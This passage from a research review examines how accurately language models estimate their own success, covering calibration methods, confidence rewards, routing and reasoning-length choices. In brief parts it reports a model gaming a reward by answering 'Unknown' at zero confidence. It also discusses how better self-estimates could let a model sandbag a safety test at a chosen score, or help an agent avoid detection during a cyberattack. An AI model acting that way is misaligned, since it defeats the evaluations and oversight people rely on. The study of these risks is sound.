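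Neither model was noticeably better at predicting itself. Xiao and colleagues report prediction accuracies of 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen, but Llama got 78.3% of the test questions right and Qwen 83.5%, so always predicting success would have scored at least as well. Accuracy is too coarse a measure here to rule out a small advantage in self-prediction.

When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. Once an answer has been given, knowing the right answer seems to matter more for judging it than being the model that gave it.

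#### Questions on which similar models differ

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons hide self-knowledge because models too often get the same questions right and wrong. The three models tested, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had the same result on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A prediction from Gemma's activations that Gemma will get a question right therefore usually holds for Llama too.

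Researchers trained probes to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. Across all the questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. On questions that only one of the two models got right, probes using the model's own activations did better in all nine factual comparisons, closing about 5% of the gap between the AUROC of probes using the other model's activations and a perfect score. They had no advantage in mathematics.

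The effect is smaller than it may seem. Ashuach and colleagues later published results that include a model with 32 billion parameters. On factual questions that divided the models, the figures for each model's best layer imply an AUROC of roughly 0.53 to 0.61 from its own activations, compared with 0.48 to 0.60 from another model's. Across all factual questions, a model's own activations reached about 0.75 to 0.8. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because questions that divide similar models probably vary less in difficulty.

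The comparison may also favour the model's own activations. The other model's activations partly reflect that model's chance of success, and on these questions the two models always get opposite results. A probe that uses the other model's activations to predict the first model's result could therefore score below chance, which would widen the gap. But this could only happen if the activations contained something specific to the other model, so the advantage is still evidence that a self-signal exists.

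The location of the advantage within the network also supports a real signal. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers, which mostly process wording, became reliable about a quarter to two fifths of the way through, and then grew, as one would expect if the signal came from retrieving a fact. Fact retrieval would also explain the difference between subjects. Whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on its training, and Aijaz and colleagues likewise found that models overlap less in the facts they know than in those they don't. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which any model can read.

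Much of the rest of the signal came from a question's subject. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing on the three factual sets, and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, the probes did no better than chance, because a word like "savings" doesn't indicate how many steps the calculation needs.

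Models probably have some information about their own abilities. The nine factual comparisons and the Delegate Game both suggest this, although unmeasured cues could partly explain the game's result. But this information is small compared with what anyone could infer from the question, and it did not appear in the mathematics tests.

This bears on borderline tasks because Ashuach and colleagues suggest that questions on which similar models differ lie near the boundary. They sampled only one answer per question, so they can't show how many of these questions have a success probability near one half and how many are opaque. An estimator would need a self-signal to judge the opaque questions, and on the questions that divided these models, that signal was barely better than guessing. Larger models may have a stronger self-signal, as Ackerman's trend suggests, but outside researchers can't run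 the same comparison on the leading closed models because they can't access the activations.

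## What makes the estimates better?

A model's estimates of its own success can improve in calibration, in discrimination or in both. If a model succeeds at a task on half its attempts, the best estimate it can make in advance is 50%, so the challenge is to tell such tasks apart from others.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

*Rescaling* leaves the model alone and corrects its estimates. Researchers collect estimates and outcomes for a set of tasks, fit a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates, and apply it to later estimates. A common version, *Platt scaling*, fits two numbers, a and b:

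logit(corrected) = a × logit(stated) + b

This adjustment can undo both compression and lift. In the earlier invented example, a judge with both faults stated 69% when the true chance was 50%. With a = 2 and b = −1.6, the formula turns 69% into 50% and corrects all the judge's other estimates. The temperature adjustment that Kadavath and colleagues used changes only a, so it can't remove lift.

Rescaling estimates with a strictly increasing function doesn't improve discrimination. AUROC depends only on whether each success received a higher, lower or equal estimate compared with each failure, and the rescaling doesn't change any of these comparisons.

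Li and colleagues rescaled Kimi K2.6's estimates of whether it had enough information to answer a question. Their Brier scores compare each estimate with a pass rate from ten answers instead of a single outcome, so they are lower than ordinary Brier scores would be:

| Questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency hospital admissions | 0.219 | 0.124 | 0.69 |
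| Medical exam cases | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.71 |
| Three-step factual questions | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.75 |

Rescaling removes average bias but can't separate borderline tasks from others with the same estimate. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, when its actual chance is 50% on 60 of them and 10% on the other 40. The overall success rate is 34%, so rescaling changes every 80% to 34%. The estimates are now calibrated, but they are 16 points too low for the borderline tasks and 24 points too high for the hard ones.

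A correction that works for one model or subject may be wrong for another. Before rescaling, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three sets of questions, while Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. Qwen3.5-4B was overconfident on the exam cases and underconfident on the other two sets.

### Agreement among repeated attempts

If a model answers a question ten times and gives the same answer nine times, the 90% agreement can serve as an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right, even when nobody knows the correct answer.

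Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested estimates based on ten answers per question. A second model compared the answers and grouped those with the same meaning. Each group's share of the ten answers became the estimated probability that its answer was right. These estimates could be well calibrated, but they were very weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. The method also takes a lot of computation, with ten attempts and up to 45 comparisons per question.

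Agreement measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 every time. At least one of those numbers came up five or more times, so this method would have rated a wrong answer at least 50% likely to be right. Agreement works better when wrong answers differ. In the same paper, the model gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday.

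Checking how often a model's repeated answers agree can help identify variable tasks. If the model is right half of the time and its wrong answers differ, about half of its answers will agree. With ten answers, that share is typically off by about 16 percentage points. The method can't help with opaque tasks when the model always gives the same answer, because agreement is then 100% whether the answer is right or wrong.

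If a program can grade the attempts, as with code that has reliable tests, their pass rate is a better estimate of difficulty than how much they agree. But then the user often doesn't need the estimate, because they can just keep an attempt that passed.

### Asking about effort instead of confidence

In earlier experiments, asking a model to look for bugs, or to estimate its score without answering, changed its confidence but did not reliably improve discrimination. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) instead based their questions on a psychological theory of how people appraise situations. After answering, a model rated effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem, goal relevance and confidence from 1 to 10. They tested 12 models on 38 tasks, including coding, physics and moral judgement, split into a standard set and a hard set.

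Ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than confidence did. The table shows how far the AUROC of the best single rating exceeded that of confidence, in percentage points:

| Models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Open | 8.4 | 8.9 |

These gains are somewhat inflated because they come from comparing the best of several ratings with confidence alone. Confidence is one of the candidates, so the gain can't be negative, and picking the highest of several noisy scores would produce some gain by chance. But chance would not make effort and ability score highest so consistently.

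In practice, someone has to choose which rating to use before seeing the results. Effort ratings were usually best for tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings were more often best for recalling facts. Averaging all the ratings was 7 to 12 points worse than using confidence alone. A statistical model that learned from graded answers how to combine the ratings did 5 to 17 points better.

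Effort ratings also looked better calibrated than confidence ratings after the researchers converted both into rough probabilities. However, an effort rating of 7 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of success, so someone who needs a probability would still have to fit a curve to graded answers.

Reflecting on effort before answering helped some models decide which hard questions to decline. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 35% after reflecting on its confidence and 39% after reflecting on effort. GPT 5.2 mini scored almost the same either way (45.6% and 45.7%), and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse after reflecting on effort than on confidence.

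The ratings may contain some information about the model that gave them. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and the ratings still helped predict failure after the researchers controlled for an outside measure of difficulty. But the researchers didn't sort the questions by pass rate, so the ratings may help less on borderline tasks.

#### A quick yes or no

In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they could answer a question accurately, yes or no. They took a weighted average of the probability of "yes" across several layers of the network and several positions in the prompt. This method requires no training, and the model doesn't have to generate an answer, so it takes much less computation than having the model attempt the question repeatedly.

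For the smallest model, with 3.8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.65 on trivia and 0.61 on science questions. Reading only the final layer at the last position worked equally well on both sets. The experiment doesn't show whether the method can identify variable tasks, because a question counted as answerable if the model's single most likely answer was right.

### Training on graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and discrimination. They used models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, which newer models have long surpassed. They collected about 20,000 answers from each model, graded them right or wrong, and trained a small set of added parameters to predict the grade. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to get most of the improvement.

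Calibration depended heavily on the training method. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model's predictions reduced the average calibration error from 30% to 11%, but AUROC rose only from 0.70 to 0.72.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with different, incorrect ones but kept the original marks. The only useful pattern left was which questions the model tended to get wrong. The resulting estimates were surprisingly good, but clearly worse than those from normal training. The normal estimates therefore depended on both the question and the answer.

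The trained estimates worked on subjects that were rare in the training data. They transferred less well to new question formats, especially from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. A probe that left the model's features unchanged did not transfer well in that direction.

Judging a finished answer could help on tasks where a model's answers vary between attempts, because the answer may contain a visible mistake. Kapoor and colleagues didn't test this, since they used only each model's most likely answer to each question.

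### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For reasoning problems, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score is p, whatever confidence it states. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in this reward discourages confident mistakes.

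Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam where "I don't know" earns nothing and wrong answers lose no marks. On a one-mark question, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 marks on average, while a blank earns nothing. The researchers argue that most evaluations of language models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty in this way, and that the scoring should change.

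*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative scoring rule from a later paper by Kalai and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). A right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than t. If t is 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, so the model should answer only if p is above 75%.

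#### Why the true probability scores best

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a reward that depends on the stated confidence, q. They subtracted the Brier score, whose average splits into the error of the estimate and the noise in the outcome:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the second term by stating a different confidence. The first term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. A scoring method with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

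Using this penalty alone would encourage models to fail on purpose. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence costs nothing, while an honest attempt at a task with a p of 50% costs 0.25 on average. Damani and colleagues therefore also gave one point for a right answer, which makes the expected reward:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

If the model's confidence is accurate, its expected reward is p², where p is the probability that its answer is right. This is greater than zero whenever the model has any chance of success, and it rises with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right.

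The weights matter. With a double Brier penalty, the expected reward for accurate confidence is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt, compared with 0 for a deliberate failure:

| True p | Brier penalty only | Right answer plus Brier penalty | Right answer plus double penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
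| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |

Tan and colleagues tested these incentives by training a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on questions that came with source passages, some of which they had removed. The share of right answers was:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Right answer plus Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
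| Right answer plus double penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Where the rewards allowed it, the model sometimes gamed them by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The double penalty hurt most on hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. It barely lowered accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

#### Results on familiar and new tasks

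Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a similar set of questions with missing passages. In each response, the model answered the question, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. The table compares it with a model that they trained only to answer correctly:

| Test questions | Reward | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Right answer only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
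| Same kind as in training | Right answer plus Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Right answer only | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Right answer plus Brier penalty | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward improved calibration and discrimination with little loss of accuracy. The first row is what we would expect from a model that gets 37% of its answers wrong but states nearly 100% confidence in every one.

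Calibration was much worse on new kinds of question. The average error was 0.21, seven times as large as on familiar questions, though less than half that of the model trained only to answer correctly. Similarly, training on mathematics gave a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects.

The gain in discrimination on familiar questions was also less impressive than it looks in the table. When the model was trained only on correctness, the probability it assigned to its own answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on these questions. This was slightly better than the trained confidence, although the probability was badly calibrated. On the new sets, the trained confidence was better, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60.

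The reward mattered much more than the written analysis. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Averaging several analyses of the same answer improved the Brier score only modestly, because the model usually gave similar estimates each time. When the model attempted a task several times, weighting each answer's vote by the model's stated confidence gave better accuracy than a simple majority vote.

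Borderline tasks are hard to learn from with this reward because single outcomes are noisy. Suppose p is 50%. Stating 70% instead of 50% raises a model's reward by 0.16 when it succeeds and lowers it by 0.24 when it fails. This lowers the reward by only 0.04 on average, so the model needs many examples to learn that 70% is too high. Damani and colleagues didn't report results by pass rate, so it is unclear how well their model learned to judge borderline tasks.

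Later methods change what the model learns to express. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* trains an internal measure of confidence instead of a written number. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about several possible answers.

### Estimates that change with the evidence

These methods all train a model to judge an answer it has already given. Li and colleagues instead trained models to estimate p before answering, and to revise the estimate when new evidence changed p.

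The model was asked whether to answer now or seek more information, and the probability it gave to answering was used as the estimate. Training adjusted this probability to match the success rate from ten answers, which served as a soft label. The training for P(IK) also used soft labels of this kind, but here the model was given the same question with different evidence.

This improved calibration and discrimination for all four models on all three sets of questions. For Kimi K2.6 on the emergency admissions, the Brier score fell from 0.219 to 0.105 (rescaling lowered it to 0.124), and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.84. The estimates also followed the evidence better. The correlation between changes in the estimate and changes in the success rate was 0.47, compared with 0.25 for verbalized confidence.

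In one exam case, a newborn had a bowel obstruction and the correct diagnosis was Hirschsprung disease. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's estimates as the evidence changed:

| Evidence | Success rate | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 40% | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

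After training, the model recognised that only the biopsy settled the diagnosis. Its estimates for the two borderline versions were close to the measured success rates, but it gave about the same estimate when the success rate was 20%. With only ten answers per version, the difference between 20% and 40% could be due to chance.

This method could help on borderline tasks because it trains directly on success rates between 0% and 100%. However, errors were still large after training, with Brier scores corresponding to a root-mean-square error of 28 to 38 percentage points across the models and question sets. Very little of this error came from measuring success with only ten answers.

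Including cases with incomplete evidence in training improved the estimates. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B only on complete cases for the same number of steps, its AUROC on the emergency admissions was 0.75 instead of 0.82.

The improvement in calibration did not always carry over to new cases. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the exam cases and tested it on the emergency admissions, its Brier score was 0.167, worse than the 0.124 it had without training. Its AUROC still improved from 0.69 to 0.75, which means it got better at telling easier cases from harder ones even though its probability estimates became less accurate. One likely reason for the less accurate estimates is that the model succeeded on about 50% of the exam versions but 81% of the admissions.

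The method doesn't depend on self-knowledge either. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, trained on Kimi K2.6's success rates without seeing its answers, predicted Kimi's success about as well as Kimi predicted its own.

### Learning from users' reactions

A model could also learn its strengths from how users react to its answers. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models and simulated users. In each session, a model attempted 50 multiple-choice questions from 20 subjects. The users could correct mistakes in the three subjects they knew well, but in other subjects they sometimes accepted wrong answers or gave no clear judgment. The model then read the history and estimated its accuracy in each subject.

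For 15 of the 18 models, estimates made with the history were less accurate than those made without it. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 14 to 16 points, and GLM-5's rose from 10 to 43. Qwen3.6-Plus was one of the three that improved, and its error fell from 28 to 18 points.

A session had only two or three questions per subject on average, so even accurate feedback would be weak evidence of a model's lasting strengths. Yin and colleagues also tried several statistical methods for estimating accuracy in each subject from the users' reactions. For 14 of the models, using the average feedback across all subjects as the estimate for every subject worked better than any of those methods. That average reflects the model's overall success rate but doesn't show which subjects it is strong or weak in.

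Missing and incorrect feedback caused part of the problem. In a separate test with 398 questions, GPT-5.5's average error was about 1 point when every answer had a correct label, but 29 points when 30% of the labels were wrong. When researchers gave the models the accuracy figures, all 18 repeated them exactly.

An accurate record of past performance may still be a poor guide to new questions. A further test used a model's results on four questions per subject to predict its results on the next four. The subject records predicted these results better than the model's overall average in only two of six setups. Even a perfect record by subject would give every question in a subject the same estimate, so it couldn't identify the borderline ones.

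## How much harm do wrong estimates near the boundary do?

A wrong estimate does harm only if it changes a decision. If a user would hand over a task whether the model gave a 60% or a 90% chance of success, confusing the two does no harm. A self-estimate can affect whether a model attempts a task, whether it answers a question or says "I don't know", how long it reasons, and whether it passes the task to a stronger model. In each case, the harm from a mistake is the difference in value between the option chosen and the better one, which is small near the threshold for the decision.

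### The cost of one wrong decision

Suppose a success gains 1, a failure loses 1, and declining the task gives 0. If the model's chance of success is p, accepting the task is worth on average:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

Accepting a task has a positive expected payoff when p, the chance of success, is above the threshold of 50%. Wrongly accepting a task loses 0.10 on average when p is 45% and 0.80 when p is 10%. Wrongly declining one forgoes an average gain of 0.10 when p is 55% and 0.80 when p is 90%.

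The most frequent mistakes are therefore the cheapest. The table again assumes that errors in judged difficulty follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one unit on the Rasch scale:

| True p | Chance of deciding wrongly | Cost of a wrong decision | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 45% or 55% | 42% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 33% or 67% | 24% | 0.34 | 0.08 |
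| 10% or 90% | 1.4% | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The average loss from wrong estimates is zero at the boundary and largest for tasks with a p of about one third or two thirds. Those tasks are close enough to the boundary for mistakes to be common, but far enough from it for each mistake to matter.

An overconfident model that rates every task at 70% accepts all of them. It loses nothing on tasks with a p above 50%, 0.10 on each task at 45%, and 0.80 on each task at 10%. Most of the loss may come from hard tasks, where several experiments also found the most overconfidence.

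### When errors near one half are expensive

The gain from a success and the loss from a failure need not be equal. If a success gains G, a failure loses L, and the probability of success is p, accepting a task has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when p is above the threshold t = L / (G + L). A wrong decision lowers the expected value by (G + L) times the distance between p and t. In the exam-style scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed, G is 1 and L is t/(1 − t), which gives a threshold of t.

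Suppose a script saves an hour if it works but takes nine hours to clean up after if it fails. The threshold for running it is then a 90% chance of success. Running it loses an hour on average if the chance is 80%, and four hours if the chance is 50%. Mistaking a task with even odds for a safe one therefore wastes a lot of time here, because even odds are far below the threshold.

Small errors also add up. Wrongly accepting one task with a 10% chance of success does as much harm on average as wrongly accepting eight with a 45% chance, but a company that hands over thousands of tasks may still lose more from the 45% tasks. If it accepts 10,000 of them, it ends up with about 1,000 more failures than successes.

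Many people with different stakes may also rely on the same estimate. Suppose their thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and G and L always add up to 2, as in the first example. If the model states a chance of s and the true chance is p, the average loss is (s − p)², which is the part of the Brier score that comes from a poor estimate. This loss depends only on the size of the error, so an error of 20 percentage points causes an average loss of 0.04 whether the true chance is 50% or 10%.

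The user can also check the result before using it. Suppose a success is a gain of 1, using a failed result is a loss of 1, and the attempt itself involves no loss. Suppose also that the effort of checking counts as a loss of 0.2, and that a check always detects a failure and lets the user discard the failed result without further loss. If p is the chance of success, checking is worth p − 0.2, which is better than either declining or using the result unchecked when p is between 20% and 80%. At 50%, checking is worth 0.30, while the other two options are worth nothing. A user who is told "90%" about such a task will probably skip the check and lose that 0.30. The choice between accepting and declining therefore matters little for a borderline task, but a check is worth most there.

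### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models make good decisions from their own estimates. They offered each model nine contracts, one after another, each to write a short Python program. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to submit a program, and it learned the result and its total profit before the next offer. The earlier contracts stayed in the prompt, and the instructions included a warning that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. Reasoning models had to decide without reasoning first.

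On average, half of the contracts were solvable. The researchers drew them from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, with slight adjustments for two newer models. They used every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, which gave 512 sequences. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would make no profit on average. A model that perfectly predicted its success would earn an average of 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 per sequence.

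All the models remained overconfident, with average estimates above 50% even after several failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and accepted far fewer contracts. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half, which was the right proportion, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than at the start. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so more capable models did not always make better decisions.

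The gains came mainly from accepting fewer contracts. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve, and the other successful models' improved only slightly. The models must already have been giving somewhat higher estimates to solvable tasks, because declining contracts at random would not have helped. If a model accepts a share a of the solvable contracts and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is (a − b)/2. Random declining lowers a and b equally, so the profit stays at zero. The models had been accepting so many contracts that the difference in their estimates had little effect. Suppose a model estimates 90% for most solvable tasks and 80% for most unsolvable ones. It gains nothing from the difference if it accepts everything above 50%, but it gains a lot if it accepts only those above 85%.

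#### Good decisions from bad estimates

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their estimates. For each level of profit so far, they found the threshold in the estimates that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. The models were risk-averse and required better than even odds before risking a dollar. Their risk aversion partly made up for their overconfidence, and it explains why a modest fall in their estimates led them to decline many more contracts.

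Two features of the study weaken the evidence that the models decide rationally. The models wrote each estimate just before the decision in the same short reply, so they may have chosen a decision that would look consistent with the estimate. The researchers also tested the thresholds on the same decisions they had used to fit them.

The experiment provides little evidence about borderline tasks because the selection left out most of them. It excluded the 676 tasks that some of the models solved and others failed. The remaining contracts were probably close to certain successes or certain failures, so a wrong acceptance usually cost nearly the full dollar. Each contract looked like an even bet to a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart. These are opaque tasks, and the $4.50 is what better self-knowledge would be worth. If every contract had had a p of exactly 50%, no strategy could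 have made a profit on average.

Better self-estimates could also make models more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent carrying out a cyberattack, where a failed action could lead to detection. If the agent could predict which actions would fail, it could avoid them. They also discuss a model that deliberately scores below its ability on a safety test. To hit a chosen score, it has to predict which questions it can answer. An overconfident model would score below its target, which might reveal that it was underperforming on purpose.

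### Passing a task to another model

Whether a model should pass a task to a stronger, more expensive one depends on the difference between their chances of success, and a self-estimate gives only the model's own chance. If a success is worth 1 and the stronger model costs an extra 0.1, passing the task on is worthwhile only when the stronger model's chance is more than 10 percentage points higher. If both models have a 50% chance, the cheaper one should keep the task. If the cheaper model has a 5% chance and the stronger one 95%, keeping the task loses 0.80 in expected value, after accounting for the stronger model's extra cost.

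Many companies use a router, a program that reads each question and chooses a model to answer it. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five sets of questions. Like a model judging a task's difficulty for itself, these routers must predict success before an attempt, but they are separate from the models whose success they predict.

The researchers measured each router against an *oracle*, an imaginary router that always picks a model that answers correctly, if there is one. The best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than the oracle. The top five methods differed by only about 0.2 points on average. One of the five looked up similar past questions and chose the model that had done best on them.

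A large part of the loss came from questions that only a few of the available models answered correctly, which Lu and colleagues define as at most three models or 30% of them, whichever is more. The table gives averages over 12 routers, and "shortfall" is the difference in accuracy between the oracle and the routers:

| Question set | Share of questions that few models answered | Shortfall on those questions | Shortfall on the others | Share of the total shortfall |
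|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 13% | 52 points | 5 points | 64% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 9% | 66 points | 5 points | 53% |
| R2-Bench | 16% | 52 points | 5 points | 68% |
| Nine-by-30k | 14% | 66 points | 7 points | 65% |
| EmbedLLM | 43% | 57 points | 11 points | 81% |

On these questions, the routers kept choosing models that were strong overall, although correct answers were spread much more evenly across models. The routers had learned which models are generally good, but not which one would succeed on a particular question. Small errors also added up on CARROT/SPROUT, where the easier questions had a shortfall of only 5 points but were so numerous that they caused almost half of the total shortfall.

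Questions that few models can answer aren't necessarily borderline for any of them. One model may always answer a question about an obscure fact correctly while the others always get it wrong. Choosing one of the others then guarantees a wrong answer where a correct one was certain, which is why these questions account for so much of the loss.

Lu and colleagues expanded one training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger text-analysis model and trained it specifically for routing. With these changes, eight routers improved by only 1.24 points on average and were still about 13 points behind the oracle. The researchers suggest letting routers see part of a model's attempt, since the question alone may not be enough to predict where that model will struggle.

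Some of the remaining gap is impossible to close because the oracle chooses models based on which answers turned out to be right, so it benefits from luck. If nine models each have an independent 30% chance on a question, at least one will be right 96% of the time, but no router could do better than 30%. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers sampled ten answers per model and counted a model as correct if most of its answers were. About 93% of the gap remained, so luck in single answers explains little of it. But this test still gives the oracle full credit for choosing a model with a p of 60%, which would fail in four out of ten real attempts.

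### Deciding how long to reason

A model that can reason at length also has to decide when to do so. Long reasoning is worth the extra computation if it raises the chance of success enough, so it is wasted on tasks the model would solve without it and on tasks it would fail even with it.

In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tested ways of making this choice before any reasoning begins. They used small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since surpassed. One method had the model state its confidence and skipped the reasoning if it was high. Another had the model produce a trial answer and measured how widely it spread its probabilities over the possible words of that answer.

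The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The share of questions on which it skipped long reasoning is in brackets. The "random" columns show the calculated accuracy expected if it had skipped long reasoning on the same share of questions, chosen at random.

| Test | Always reason | Never reason | Stated confidence | Random, same share | Trial answer | Random, same share |
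|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 87.6% | 89.5% (73%) | 88.9% | 92.2% (18%) | 91.4% |
| MATH-500 | 93.0% | 78.0% | 82.6% (77%) | 81.5% | 92.6% (8%) | 91.7% |
| GPQA | 47.5% | 19.2% | 29.3% (55%) | 32.1% | 48.0% (27%) | 39.9% |

Stated confidence was hardly better than chance on mathematics and slightly worse on science. Reasoning more than doubled the model's accuracy on GPQA, but the model still skipped it on over half the questions and lost 18 points. It lost only 3 points from the same kind of mistake on GSM8K, because it could solve most of those problems without reasoning.

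The trial answers worked better, especially on GPQA. But Tan and colleagues picked the method's threshold by hand after seeing the results, so the method would probably do worse on new questions. They also found that no method was consistently best across models and tests. Their largest model sometimes started reasoning even when told to skip it, so on some tests choosing the short mode saved nothing.

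#### Training the choice

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, trained models to choose between a short and a long mode with the first piece of text they produce. For each mathematics problem, the researchers sampled eight short and eight long attempts and rewarded each choice according to how many of its eight attempts were right, with a small bonus for the short mode. This compares the two modes directly, so the model doesn't need to estimate its chance of success in either one.

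After training, Qwen3-8B used long reasoning on 25% of the MATH500 problems and 56% of the much harder AIME 2024 problems, so it had learned to reason more on the harder test. It was less good at choosing which problems within a test to reason about at length. On MATH500, it got 90.5% right, compared with an estimated 87.2% if it had used long reasoning on a random 25% of the problems. On AIME 2024, it got 52.9%, about the same as the estimated 53.0% for random choice. The comparison is rough because the estimates use the original model's scores, and training may also have changed how well the model solves problems in each mode.

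Another of their tests fits the argument that each error near a threshold does little harm. A small model skipped long reasoning whenever its internal preference for a short answer exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, it skipped the reasoning on 62 of 500 problems and got 419 right, one more than when it always reasoned. At 0.70, it skipped it on 155 problems and got 411 right. The 93 extra short answers therefore led to about eight fewer right answers, or 0.09 per extra short answer. A company has to weigh those eight mistakes against the computation saved. Kim and colleagues warn that this preference is only weakly calibrated, so a threshold that suits one set of problems may not suit another.

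### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have published documents that describe how their models should express uncertainty. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. As part of honesty, it asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence, to acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has".

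A model can report its confidence faithfully and still be badly calibrated. Suppose its internal signals indicate an 80% chance of success and it states 80%, but it succeeds only half the time. Its internal estimates need to improve. Another model might have accurate internal signals but always write "90%", in which case only its reporting needs to change.

The constitution also says that giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone is dishonest, and that an unhelpful response is not automatically safe. A model that declined every task with a p near 50% would avoid some failures but give up about as many successes. Askell and colleagues say the document describes what Anthropic intends, and acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it.

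OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, along with controlling side effects and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. An update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. Like the constitution, the Model Spec is therefore evidence of what the developer wants, not of how well the models judge themselves.

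### What a user can do with "50%"

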